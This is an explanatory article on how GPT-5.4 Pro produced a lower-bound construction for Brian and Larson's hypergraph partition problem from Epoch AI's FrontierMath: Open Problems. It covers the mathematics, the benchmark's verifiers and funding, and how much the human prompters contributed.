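# How GPT-5.4 Pro produced the Ramsey hypergraph proof and how Epoch AI confirmed it

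## What was the open problem?

In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite objects. The problem belonged to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved research questions that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. It was the first in the set that AI solved, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, contributed the problem, which came from his 2019 work with Paul Larson.

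### Partitions in hypergraphs

An ordinary graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. In a hypergraph, an edge can be any subset of the vertices, so it may contain one vertex, three, or all of them. A vertex that lies in no edge is called isolated.

The hypergraph contains a partition of size n if some of its edges can be chosen so that n vertices each lie in exactly one of them. The name fits because the chosen edges divide those n vertices into separate groups. Other vertices may lie in two or more chosen edges, or in none, but they don't count toward n.

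Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, the web page for the problem, defines H(n) as the largest number of vertices in a hypergraph that has no isolated vertices and no partition of size greater than n. Without the rule about isolated vertices, there would be no largest number, since one could add any number of unused vertices to a hypergraph. "Ramsey-style" refers to Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure can grow before it must contain some orderly piece. In this problem the orderly piece is a partition of size greater than n, which every hypergraph with more than H(n) vertices, none of them isolated, must contain.

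A longer document of the same title, which Brian wrote for Epoch AI, has a convenient small example, with vertices 1 to 8 and four edges:

A = {1,3,4,5}, B = {2,3,4,5}, C = {4,5,6,7}, D = {4,5,6,8}.

Every vertex lies in some edge. The largest partition can be found by going through every choice of edges and counting the vertices that lie in exactly one chosen edge. Four edges allow fifteen non-empty choices, and symmetry reduces the number to check.

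| Edges chosen | Vertices in exactly one chosen edge | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any single edge | All four of its vertices | 4 |
| A and B | 1, 2 | 2 |
| C and D | 7, 8 | 2 |
| One of A, B with one of C, D | For A and C: 1, 3, 6, 7 | 4 |
| Any three edges | For A, B and C: 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 |
| All four | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 |

No choice gives more than 4, so a hypergraph with eight vertices can avoid partitions larger than 4. This means H(4) is at least 8. A hypergraph whose existence proves a lower bound on H(n) is called a witness.

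### The old lower bound

Brian and Larson (2019), in *Choosing between incompatible ideals*, gave a recipe that builds a witness for every n out of smaller ones. Split n into two halves, ⌊n/2⌋ and ⌊(n+1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The halves are equal when n is even and differ by one when n is odd. Take a witness for each half, on separate vertices, and set them side by side. Then create ⌊n/2⌋ new vertices and add all of them to every edge of both. Write k_n for the number of vertices this produces. The recipe starts from a lone vertex, so k_1 = 1, and for every larger n the two smaller witnesses and the new vertices add up to

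k_n = k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋ + ⌊n/2⌋.

Two cases show that the result has no partition larger than n. If one chooses a single edge, its old part has at most ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ vertices, because a single edge is itself a partition and the smaller witness has none larger than that. Adding the ⌊n/2⌋ new vertices gives at most n. If one chooses two or more edges, none of the new vertices counts, because each lies in every chosen edge. That leaves at most ⌊n/2⌋ old vertices from one witness and at most ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ from the other, for a total of at most n.

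Brian and Larson draw the same object as a tree. The ⌊n/2⌋ new vertices form a trunk, the trunk forks into the two smaller trees, and each edge of the hypergraph is a path from the root to a tip.

The eight-vertex example is the case n = 4. For n = 1, the witness is a single vertex in its own edge. For n = 2, adding one new vertex to two such edges gives {1,3} and {2,3}. A second copy on new vertices gives {6,7} and {6,8}. For n = 4, adding vertices 4 and 5 to all four edges gives A, B, C and D.

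The first ten values of k_n are 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16, 20, 22 and 25. Two later values matter for what follows:

k_15 = 7 + k_7 + k_8 = 7 + 16 + 20 = 43

k_20 = 10 + k_10 + k_10 = 10 + 25 + 25 = 60

This recipe involves some waste, even in the small example. Choosing A and B together gives a partition of size 2, when the rules would allow 4. The same happens on a larger scale for larger n. If one chooses several edges, all from the same half, then neither the trunk nor the other half contributes anything, and the partition has size at most about n/2.

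### The upper bound

Brian and Larson first show that H(n) is finite, which isn't obvious, with a short argument. They remove edges one at a time until removing any other edge would isolate a vertex. Each remaining edge then has at least one vertex that lies in no other remaining edge. Choosing all the remaining edges gives a partition at least as large as the number of edges, so at most n edges remain. Each edge has at most n vertices, since it is a partition by itself, so the hypergraph has at most n² vertices.

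Their sharper bound is

H(n) ≤ n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

The proof adds up n inequalities with weights that come from a row of Pascal's triangle, but one can restate it as a matter of averages. Treat the hypergraph as having exactly n edges, padding with empty ones if it has fewer. For each number s from 1 to n, look at all the ways of choosing s edges and take the average number of vertices that lie in exactly one chosen edge. Call this average P(s). None of these choices can give more than n, so P(s) is at most n. Now form the weighted sum

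P(1)/1 + P(2)/2 + ... + P(n)/n.

Each vertex adds exactly 1 to this sum, whether it lies in one edge or in all of them. Brian and Larson derive this surprising step from standard identities for binomial coefficients. The sum therefore equals the number of vertices. Since every P(s) is at most n, the sum is also at most n + n/2 + ... + n/n, which is the bound.

In the eight-vertex example, the averages are P(1) = 4, P(2) = 10/3, P(3) = 4 and P(4) = 4. Dividing each P(k) by k and adding the results gives 4 + 5/3 + 4/3 + 1 = 8, the number of vertices, as expected. The ceiling for n = 4 is 4 + 2 + 4/3 + 1 = 8⅓, so a ninth vertex is impossible and H(4) is exactly 8. The example falls short of the ceiling by a third entirely because of the two wasteful pairs, A with B and C with D.

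To come near the ceiling, a better construction would need almost every choice of edges to yield a partition of nearly the full size n, and choices of few edges carry the most weight. The tree recipe fails at this for large n because a fair share of those choices fall within one half.

The lower bound, given by the recursion for k_n, grows like ½ n log₂ n, or about 0.72 n ln n, while the upper bound grows like n ln n. The two bounds therefore have the same order of growth but different constants, and for very large n the upper bound is nearly 39 percent larger. Brian and Larson conjectured that the upper bound has the right constant, so that H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n), where the last term stands for anything that grows more slowly than n log n. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a project that formalises the AI's argument, explains that GPT-5.4 Pro's lower bound and Brian and Larson's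 upper bound together prove this conjecture.

### Where the question came from

Nobody set out to study partitions in hypergraphs. The question grew out of infinite series. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... has a finite total, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms alone to minus infinity. Mathematicians call a series conditionally convergent when it converges but would stop converging if one made all its terms positive. Given such a series, one can pick a set of positions so that the terms in those positions add up to plus or minus infinity. The set then sends the series to infinity. (Swinging back and forth without settling doesn't qualify.)

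This is trivial for one series but hard when a single set of positions has to work for several, because a set that collects positive terms from one series may collect a mixture from another. In *Three conditionally convergent series* (2018), Brian proved that for any three conditionally convergent series some set sends all three to infinity, and gave an example of four series for which no set does. He had been studying the smallest number of series that no single set can send to infinity together, and had expected it to be an uncountable infinity rather than 4. In a later version of their joint paper, Brian and Larson wrote that this surprise led them to the general question of how many series are needed to guarantee that some set sends at least n of them to infinity together.

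In the hypergraph, each series is a vertex, and each edge comes from a tame set of positions. A set is tame if it never picks out both an infinite positive total and an infinite negative total from the same series. Its edge contains the series that it sends to infinity. When several tame sets are merged, a series in exactly one of their edges still goes to infinity, because the other sets contribute only a finite amount to it. A series in two of the edges may get plus infinity from one set and minus infinity from the other, so it is no longer guaranteed to go to infinity. This is why the definition of a partition requires vertices that lie in exactly one chosen edge.

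It follows that among any H(n) + 1 conditionally convergent series there are at least n + 1 that one set sends to infinity. With H(4) = 8, any nine series include five that go together. (Brian and Larson prove this in greater generality, for pairs of "ideals", which are families of sets that count as negligible. The series are a special case.)

An upper bound on H(n) gives a guarantee about series. The open problem asked for a lower bound, which gives no new fact about series and only limits how good a guarantee this approach can provide. These guarantees are not always the best possible. H(2) = 3 guarantees that four series include three that go together, but Brian had already proved that three series are enough. The best lower bound Brian and Larson could find for the series question grows only like 2n, well short of n log n. How interesting H(n) is therefore depends to a fair degree on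 whether the hypergraph question is natural in its own right, and they suggested in the paper that it might be.

### What people had tried

For n up to 4, the two bounds agree and settle H(n). Brian's document for Epoch AI extends this claim to n = 5, but the bounds there are 10 and 11, and the original paper needed a separate argument of about a page to rule out 11. For n = 6, the recipe gives 13 and the upper bound is 14. Brian and Larson found witnesses with 14 vertices, so the recipe's value is one too low. Anyone with what they call "sufficient patience" can check those witnesses by going through the 64 possible choices from six edges.

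Two students at Charlotte then took up the problem. Jacob Page wrote a master's thesis on it under Brian. In *Improved Bounds on a Combinatorial Problem*, Page (2021) replaced the tree with a stack of overlapping layers. For n ≥ 4, let n = 2^a + m, with m between 2 and 2^a + 1. The top layer has n vertices, one for each edge, and each belongs only to that edge. The next a layers have ⌊n/2⌋ vertices each. A vertex in the first of these typically belongs to two edges, a vertex in the second to four, and so on. The pattern wraps around at the sides, so the groups of edges overlap. The bottom layer has m vertices that belong to every edge. The total is n + a⌊n/2⌋ + m vertices.

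When n = 20, both a and m are 4, so the count is 20 + 40 + 4 = 64, compared with 60 from the tree. Each edge has one vertex from the top layer, then 1, 2, 4 and 8 from the four middle layers, and all four from the bottom, for a total of 20, the maximum allowed.

Page had noticed that the tree bound looked strongest when n was a power of two, and his construction improves on it mostly between powers of two. At n = 15, 16 and 17, the two give the same number. The thesis also doesn't improve the constant in front of n log n. The gain over k_n is 4 vertices at n = 24 and 8 at n = 48, so it grows roughly in proportion to n, more slowly than n log n.

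In 2022, Lauren Ostrea tackled the problem by computer search for an undergraduate honours project. For n = 7, the constructions give a lower bound of 16, and the upper bound is 18. Ostrea's Java program searched systematically for hypergraphs with 17 and 18 vertices and no partition larger than 7. It found one with 17 and ruled out 18 after running overnight, so H(7) = 17 and neither bound was tight. This was the last exact value known before the problem was given to AI models.

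| n | Tree bound k_n | Page's bound | H(n) | Upper bound, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 15 | 43 | 43 | unknown | 49 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | unknown | 71 |
| 30 | 101 | 104 | unknown | 119 |

Few mathematicians had worked on the problem, compared with the famous open problems on which whole fields have spent decades. An earlier version of Epoch AI's problem page listed Brian's estimates that about ten mathematicians were highly familiar with the problem, that between five and ten had made a serious attempt at it, and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. Brian and Larson had themselves tried and failed in 2019 and several times afterwards.

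People who knew the problem expected the lower bound to be improved first. Brian's reasons, in the document for Epoch AI, were partly intuitive. The upper bound had been much harder to prove, and the argument for the lower bound seemed coarse by comparison. Small cases also provided evidence, since the tree recipe was not optimal at n = 6 and n = 7, and Page had beaten it for most larger n. Still, the consensus was that improving either bound would take "some kind of conceptual breakthrough".

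The problem needed a new idea because there were too many hypergraphs to search by brute force. Brian worked through the case n = 15, looking for a witness with 45 vertices, two more than the best known. One can assume it has at most 15 edges, each with at most 15 vertices. In the known small witnesses, nearly all edges had size n or n − 1, so Brian considered only those sizes, which leaves about 512 billion possible edges. There are about 3.3 × 10^163 ways to choose 15 of them. A machine that tested 10^18 hypergraphs every second would need around 10^138 years to test them all.

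The estimate understates the work of a search in some respects, but overstates it in one, because it counts hypergraphs as different even when they differ only in how the vertices are numbered. A careful search would skip these duplicates. But 45 vertices can be numbered in about 10^56 ways, so skipping every duplicate would still leave more than 10^107 candidates. That is too many to check one by one, as Ostrea had done for n = 7, though a search guided by a structural guess might do far better. Even a successful search would produce a witness for only one n, while the conjecture is about every n.

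Checking a proposed witness, however, is easy. A witness with 15 edges has 32,767 non-empty subsets of edges, and one with 20 edges has about a million. For each subset, checking only requires counting the vertices that lie in exactly one of its edges.

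## What did Epoch AI count as a solution?

The problem suited FrontierMath: Open Problems, a test that has to work without human graders, because a witness is easy to check. Every question comes with a verifier, Epoch AI's term for a program that tests whether a proposed answer meets the stated conditions, so nobody needs to know the answer beforehand.

Epoch AI released a pilot version of the benchmark with 14 problems in early 2026. Its launch post, *FrontierMath*, explains that mathematicians usually publish results as written papers, which take a lot of work to judge, and that even experts make mistakes when judging them. AI systems had become better at grading written proofs, but Epoch AI didn't want to rely on them for advanced material. It therefore limited the benchmark to problems whose solutions a fairly simple program could check on an ordinary computer.

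### How a program can check an unsolved problem

Some problems require finding a single object. For example, one problem in the pilot required a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries. A program can quickly check whether a polynomial has this property, but nobody had found one that does.

Other problems ask for a construction that works for every positive integer. No program can test every integer, so Epoch AI asks for an algorithm. The verifier runs it on a "challenge set" of integers for which nobody knows a construction and which are too large for a search to succeed. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution but not a proof of one. Epoch AI accepts this limitation because requiring full proof from every verifier would have excluded many problems, according to its July 2026 Q&A page, *About FrontierMath*.

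Epoch AI could have asked for proofs as well by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It decided against this because many areas of mathematics still lacked foundations in Lean, and a solution might need concepts that nobody could yet express there. It also worried that models might exploit undiscovered bugs.

Ordinary verifiers can have faults too. Epoch AI reviews their code and tests them on variants of the problems with known solutions. Even so, in July 2026 it removed two problems, one about surfaces and one about knots, because their verifiers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

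The mathematicians who contribute problems do much of this work, and Epoch AI pays them for it. In a call for problems during the pilot, Epoch AI asked for a write-up of the problem's history, a verifier with test cases, an exact prompt for the AI and a completed survey. At least two professional mathematicians had to have tried the problem, and the verifier had to finish within an hour on a typical laptop.

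### Known answers and OpenAI's access to them

The older FrontierMath benchmark, divided into Tiers 1–4, consists of very hard problems with known answers. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, and scores one point if the answer is right. This scoring works only if the stored answers are also right. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

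OpenAI paid for Tiers 1–4 of FrontierMath. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known the details of the arrangement. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that when OpenAI released the model, it had access to all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 237 of their solutions, and to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with solutions to those 28, while Epoch AI withheld the rest.

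The open problems have a different funder, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and Epoch AI alone owns them. No answer could have leaked either, because nobody had one.

Epoch AI sells non-exclusive access to the verifiers to any buyer and puts the proceeds towards new problems. If a buyer's model solves a problem, the buyer must tell Epoch AI and the contributor, and shares the right to publish the solution with them. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Epoch AI doesn't say when OpenAI bought access, so it is unclear whether OpenAI already had it when GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem.

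A verifier could help a company train a model for a particular problem. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in a conversation published by Epoch AI about the benchmark's design that constructions of this kind offer "a clear reward signal", meaning an automatic score that training can increase. But a company gains little by buying the verifier for the hypergraph problem, since anyone can write a program that checks witnesses with 15 or 20 edges. Epoch AI also published the prompts, so outsiders could try the problems on any model they had access to.

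### The three versions of the task

The archived problem page from Epoch AI has a separate prompt for each of three versions.

| Version | What the model had to produce | Best result beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | One hypergraph with at least 64 vertices, at most 20 edges and no partition larger than 20 | 64 vertices |
| Single challenge | The same, but with at least 66 vertices | 64 vertices |
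| Full problem | A program that builds witnesses for H(n) ≥ c·k_n, for some fixed c > 1 | No construction with such a c |

The hypergraphs must not have isolated vertices. Epoch AI included warm-ups to see whether a model understood the instructions and to test the verifier. Page's construction solves the warm-up for this problem, but the earlier model GPT-5.2 Pro failed it.

The single challenge is the question as Brian first wrote it in his document for Epoch AI, except that the prompt adds a limit of 20 edges. The limit does not make the challenge harder, since a witness never needs more than n edges.

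Brian picked the numbers as a compromise. He wanted n large enough to rule out brute force and leave a clear gap between the known bounds, but small enough that a solution could be checked quickly. At n = 20, the bounds were 64 and 71. A target of 65 might have been reached by an improvement that looked trivial in hindsight, while a target close to 71 might have had no solution.

However, there may be a shortcut to 66 vertices for n = 20. Brian and Larson's tree recipe works with any two smaller witnesses, so using a 28-vertex witness for n = 10 twice would give 10 + 28 + 28 = 66 vertices. Page's construction already reaches 27 vertices for n = 10. Brian judged brute force hopeless from n = 10 onwards, but a cleverer search for n = 10 might have met the single challenge without any insight into larger n.

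The full problem asks for that insight. Its prompt defines partitions, H(n) and k_n, and then makes these demands:

- The model must show that H(n) ≥ c·k_n for some constant c greater than 1.
- The improvement may fail for small n, but must already be "in effect" for n = 15.
- The answer must be a Python function, `solution(n)`, that takes n and returns a witness as a string of edges.
- For every n up to 100, the function must finish within 10 minutes on a typical laptop.

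Since k_15 is 43, the function has to return a hypergraph with at least 44 vertices for n = 15. Page's hypergraphs don't qualify, because they only match k_15. They would also fail for large n, because Page's bound has the same leading term as k_n, so the ratio between the two falls back towards 1.

Reaching 44 vertices for n = 15 is not very hard. Brian listed 43 as the best lower bound, but combining Ostrea's 17-vertex witness for n = 7 with the usual 20-vertex witness for n = 8 in the tree recipe gives 7 + 17 + 20 = 44 vertices. This method gives no improvement for n = 16, which splits into two eights, and its gain becomes negligible relative to k_n for large n. A verifier that tested only n = 15 would therefore accept a program that falls well short of the stated task. Testing n = 16 as well would rule out this particular program.

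Larger values of n are harder to test. A hypergraph with 100 edges has about 10^30 subsets of edges, so a verifier that tries them all could handle n = 15 or n = 20 but not n = 100. The condition at n = 15 is useful because it requires the improvement to appear at a size small enough to check completely.

The prompt instructs the model to "demonstrate this improvement by providing an algorithm" and does not explicitly require a written proof. A program could therefore pass every test without anyone having shown that its construction works for all n, which would take a mathematical argument.

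The prompt also requires much less than Brian and Larson conjectured. Any fixed c above 1 would be enough, even 1.01, whereas their conjecture implies a factor that approaches about 1.39 as n grows. The prompt includes neither the conjecture nor the upper bound.

### What Brian expected of a solution

Epoch AI collected ratings from contributors before any AI had solved their problems. Litt had recommended something similar in his conversation with Greg Burnham, who leads the project. People are tempted to decide that a problem was easy once a model has solved it, which is harder to do if a mathematician said beforehand that it looked hard.

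Brian thought the ten or so mathematicians who knew the problem well were a majority of those working on the topic. The table compares his other ratings with the range Epoch AI reported for the pilot, or the minimum it asked of contributors.

| Question | Brian's rating | Pilot range or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| How many mathematicians have made a serious attempt? | 5–10 | From 2–4 to 50–100 |
| How long would an expert need? | 1–3 months | From 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years |
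| How notable would a solution be? | Moderately interesting | From moderately interesting to breakthrough |
| Where could it appear? | A standard specialty journal | At least a standard specialty journal |
| Would it lead to more mathematics? | Fairly likely | At least somewhat likely |
| Is the problem solvable as stated? | 95–99% | Target of at least 80% |

So the problem was near the easier, less prestigious end of the set, and Brian was unusually confident that it had a solution. Many contributors were very unsure even when they gave probabilities between 50 and 80 percent.

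These figures are rough. The time estimate is how long the mathematician best able to solve the problem would need, working full time, to have an even chance of success. Contributors stressed that such guesses might be "no better than noise". Litt was also sceptical of mathematicians who say they are 80 percent sure how a problem will turn out, and rated their judgement only slightly better than chance. Brian did have evidence for his confidence, since Page had already beaten the tree bound for most n.

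Litt also worried that many open problems remain unsolved because they have received little attention. For some constructions, the best known result comes from a simple search that someone ran on a laptop over a weekend. The hypergraph problem had received more effort than that, but the failure of five to ten specialists to solve it doesn't show that it is deep.

Epoch AI also listed in advance some circumstances that would make an AI solution less impressive. A human collaborator might have supplied the main idea, or the model might have found an older result, unknown to the contributor, that supplied most of the solution. A company might have used a month of supercomputer time on a conventional search. The verifier might accept an answer that doesn't achieve what the contributor wanted, as would happen with the 44-vertex trick at n = 15. During the pilot, Epoch AI credited AI with a solution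 only if the AI had reached it entirely on its own.

### The four grades of notability

In the pilot, contributors themselves placed their problems in one of four grades. The launch post illustrated each with an example:

- **Moderately interesting:** a construction of graphs that would improve a bound on certain Ramsey numbers.
- **Solid result:** a family of algebraic surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points, in a setting where nobody had constructed one.
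- **Major advance:** the polynomial of degree 23.
- **Breakthrough:** a method for deciding whether one can untie a given knot by letting the strand pass through itself exactly once.

Brian chose the lowest grade. The launch post described it only as results "of moderate interest within a subfield".

Epoch AI gave fuller definitions in July 2026, when it expanded the benchmark to 50 problems and an editorial board of three mathematicians, including Litt, reviewed the submissions. It defined a solid result as one that a strong researcher in the area would be happy to have as typical output. A major advance would get the attention of people across a broad field such as number theory, and a breakthrough would interest the typical mathematician in any field. A moderately interesting problem must be at least ten years old, have been worked on by at least two independent teams, and have connections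 to broader questions. A problem from 2019 was too recent to meet that definition, and Epoch AI removed it from the benchmark the same month.

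## Who put the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, and how much did they help?

Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, who got the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, were not professional mathematicians. Price was 23 and had no advanced mathematical training, and Barreto was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*.

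They did have practice. In late 2025 they had started giving a free version of ChatGPT randomly chosen open problems from a website that collects the questions of Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. Other people took up the idea, and an AI researcher gave both of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which includes OpenAI's latest models, to encourage their "vibe mathing". The Cambridge student newspaper Varsity credits the pair with a "fully autonomous AI proof" of the unsolved Erdős problem #728. In the same article, Barreto argued that the deepest open problems would need AI with a "fundamentally new architecture".

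Price has described his method as casual, telling Scientific American that he had been giving problems to the AI "and seeing what it can come up with". In April 2026 he used GPT-5.4 Pro this way to solve another Erdős problem, #1196, whose history he didn't know. He sent the output to Barreto, who realised it was special and alerted experts.

The two seem to have divided the work in much the same way on the hypergraph problem a month earlier. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an X post by Leeham, evidently Price. Leeham wrote that he had sent a potential solution to AcerFur, evidently Barreto, and that it had gone on to Greg Burnham at Epoch AI before any other solution. By 11 March, Burnham and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had both posted about a possible solution, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.4 Pro May Solve FrontierMath Open Problem* (2026).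 Burnham believed it was correct but was waiting for confirmation from Will Brian, who had contributed the problem.

A third person, Geby Jaff, got a model to produce a solution shortly afterwards. Epoch AI congratulated Jaff in its announcement but didn't name the model or give the prompts, so we can learn little from Jaff's success about how much help a model needed.

Barreto later said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, an article about #1196. The article gives no date for his first talks with OpenAI, so it is unclear whether he had any tie to the company in March. Such a tie might be a reason for more caution about his account, but the main evidence for the AI's authorship is a transcript that anyone can read.

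### The first prompt

Epoch AI published the transcript of the original conversation. It labels the human side only as "user", so it doesn't show whether Price or Barreto typed a given message.

The user first told the model not to search the internet, then described the task as a test of how well it could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative solutions" to a combinatorics problem and asked for a full solution. After stating the problem, the user ended with a reminder that "this unconditional argument may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements".

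The problem statement is a shortened version of Epoch AI's own prompt for the full problem. It has the same requirements, including the improvement at n = 15 and the Python function. The user left out a few code-formatting instructions and added no mathematics. The statement doesn't include Brian and Larson's upper bound, their conjecture about the true size of H(n), or the better hypergraphs that Jacob Page had found for many values of n.

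Epoch AI's prompt didn't explicitly require a written proof, whereas the user invited one by asking for a "full solution" and referring to an "argument". This difference in wording may have mattered.

The user also didn't mention that the problem was open. This may have helped, since a model that recognises an open problem might just report that it is unsolved instead of attempting it. The ban on searching could have had a similar effect, and it would also have kept the model away from Page's thesis. The transcript doesn't record tool use, so we can't be sure the model obeyed the ban. The first reply has no citation links, while a later one, written after the user had supplied a paper, does have one, which is weak evidence that the model obeyed.

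### The first reply

The model's first reply was a complete answer. It gave a way to join four smaller witnesses at once, where Brian and Larson's recipe joins two, and a proof by induction that

H(n) ≥ (57/56)·k_n for every n ≥ 15.

It ended with a Python function that builds the hypergraphs. At n = 15 the construction has 44 vertices, one more than k_15. The constant 57/56 comes from the worst case, n = 32, where the construction has 114 vertices and k_32 is 112.

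This meets every requirement of the full problem. The model's construction and the trick with Lauren Ostrea's witness both reach 44 vertices at n = 15, but the trick gives nothing at n = 16. The model's construction gives 49 vertices at n = 16, compared with 48 from the old recipe, and beats the old recipe by a factor of at least 57/56 for all larger n.

The written proof left some checks to the reader. The model asserted that "a direct check" confirms the small pattern at the centre of the construction, and that similar checks confirm the pieces that deal with remainders when n isn't a multiple of 12. It also asserted, without printing the numbers, that the inequality holds for each n from 15 to 59. These are finite calculations that a short program can repeat, so the reader needs no further idea to fill the gaps.

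The model solved the full problem in its first reply, before the user had supplied any literature or asked a follow-up question. During the pilot, Epoch AI credited an AI with a solution only if it had reached that solution entirely on its own. The first reply meets this rule about as well as any answer to a prompt could.

The user may have been lucky to choose the full problem from the three versions of the task. At n = 20, the warm-up required 64 vertices and the single challenge required 66, but the recurrence in the model's first reply gives only 62. The construction that solved the full problem would therefore have failed both, though the model might have looked for a different one if it had been given either of those versions.

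### The later prompts

The user next wrote "Great!" and asked only how the new construction behaves for large n. The model answered that its number of vertices grows like (13/24)·n log₂ n, compared with (1/2)·n log₂ n for the old bound. Their ratio approaches 13/12, so the gain for large n is about 8.3 percent, whereas the gain the model had proved for all n from 15 onwards was under 2 percent. The exchange didn't change the construction and only showed how good it already was.

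The user changed more in the third message, linking to Brian and Larson's paper, noting that "it's conjectured that we can do even better with the constant", and asking how far the model could raise it.

The model replied that the bound could be improved essentially as far as possible by joining any fixed number t of smaller witnesses instead of four. The constant rises slowly as t increases. On the scale where the old bound has the constant 0.5 and the first reply 0.542, joining 10 witnesses gives 0.581 and joining 100 gives 0.630. The limit is ln 2, about 0.693, which corresponds to H(n) ≥ (1 − o(1))·n ln n, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Brian and Larson had proved an upper bound with the same leading term, so this settled their conjecture.

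| What the user had asked for | Lower bound in the model's reply | Ratio to k_n |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to the full problem | H(n) ≥ (57/56)·k_n for n ≥ 15 | At least 1.018 |
| The growth of that construction | H(n) ≥ (13/24 + o(1))·n log₂ n | Approaches 1.083 |
| The best possible constant, given the paper | H(n) ≥ (1 − o(1))·n ln n | Approaches 1.386 |

The conversation then moved from large n to particular cases. The model wrote a function that returns hypergraphs for n from 15 to 25, including n = 20, the case in the single challenge. It described them as the best it had found in a search over ways of combining smaller pieces, but did not claim they were the best possible. It reported checking the finished hypergraphs exhaustively for n = 15, 17 and 21, and relied on the general rule for combining pieces for the others. As a next step, it proposed merging these results with the general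 construction.

In the last request, the user asked for a self-contained report that would isolate the hypergraph problem, prove the growth of the lower bound, explain how to generate witnesses in practice, and be detailed enough for review by a standard journal. The model returned a PDF, its LaTeX source (the code used to typeset it), and a program for generating witnesses. Epoch AI published this write-up next to the transcript.

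### What kinds of help did the model get?

Human help can range from typing in a question to supplying the main idea of a proof. The table covers the conversation until the model reached the conjectured constant.

| Kind of help | Did the users give it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Yes, from Epoch AI's published set |
| Stating it | Yes, by shortening Epoch AI's prompt |
| Encouragement | Yes, with the appeals to creativity and the "Great!" |
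| Supplying literature | Yes, but only after the model had solved the full problem |
| Asking for a stronger result | Yes, in the message that linked to the paper |
| Correcting errors | No |
| Supplying mathematical ideas | None of their own, though the paper contained Brian and Larson's |

The users also contributed after the discovery by deciding what the final report should contain, recognising that the output might be correct, and getting it to someone who could arrange a check.

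The encouragement was probably not essential. No one has published a comparison of GPT-5.4 Pro with and without the appeals to creativity, so their effect on this conversation is unknown. However, Epoch AI's prompt contains no such appeals, and in its later automated tests, three other models each solved the problem in one or two of four attempts.

It is harder to judge how much the paper helped. It gave the model the upper bound, the conjecture that this bound has the right constant, and the proof of the bound, none of which the first prompt had included. The proof may be the most important. Brian and Larson add up inequalities with weights from a row of Pascal's triangle, and the model's general construction also uses a row of Pascal's triangle, to determine how many vertices of each kind to add. Brian remarked that the solution "in some sense mirrors the intricacy of our upper-bound construction".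 The model may well have found the general rule partly by reading the proof of the upper bound.

But the model had already used these weights in a special case. As it noted in its third reply, the general construction with t = 4 is exactly the pattern from its first reply, including the number of copies of each kind of vertex. So it had the central object before it received the paper and found the general rule afterward. It reached the full problem without mathematical help, and it reached the conjecture after receiving the paper, which any researcher on the problem would have read. The transcript doesn't show whether it would have found the general rule from the question alone.

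The question mattered a good deal, because the model had not offered to look for a better constant in either of its first two replies. If the user had stopped after the second, the conversation would have produced a valid solution to Epoch AI's problem but left Brian and Larson's conjecture open. Asking for more, as a thesis supervisor might, takes some sense of what would count as a good result, but it doesn't tell the model how to get there.

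### Did the prompters steer the model to the answer?

One reader who commented on Epoch AI's announcement thought the two prompters and the mathematician who had formulated the problem had together searched for the sequence of prompts and responses that would make the model produce a solution. "We are deep into Clever Hans territory," the reader wrote. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small, involuntary movements of the people watching, and that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

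The comparison doesn't fit the full problem. A cue has to come before the answer, and only one message came before the first reply. It contained Epoch AI's mathematics and some general encouragement. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, so it couldn't have been given away. Brian came closest to knowing it. He said he "had previously wondered if the AI's approach might be possible", but it had seemed hard to work out. The reader counted him among the prompters, but Epoch AI describes him only as confirming the solution, and according to Leeham's post, the prompters were still waiting to hear from him after they had become confident that it was correct.

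The case that the user helped is a little stronger for the conjecture. The user mentioned that a better constant was possible, which gave the model a reason not to stop at 13/12, and the paper showed how much better the constant might get. But Brian and Larson had known the same target since 2019 and had tried several times to reach it without success.

A milder form of the objection is that the prompters may have tried many prompts and kept the one that worked. That would make the result weaker evidence of what the model does reliably, but the prompters still wouldn't be the source of the proof, since picking out a correct argument from many wrong ones isn't the same as writing it.

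One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued more broadly that the achievement means something only because humans came up with the problem, worked with the AI and verified the result. Another replied that this would describe ordinary collaborative research if the AI were a human. The first commenter is right about the problem and the verification, which came from Brian and Epoch AI. "Worked with the AI" fairly describes the later part of the conversation, but it overstates how much people helped before the first reply.

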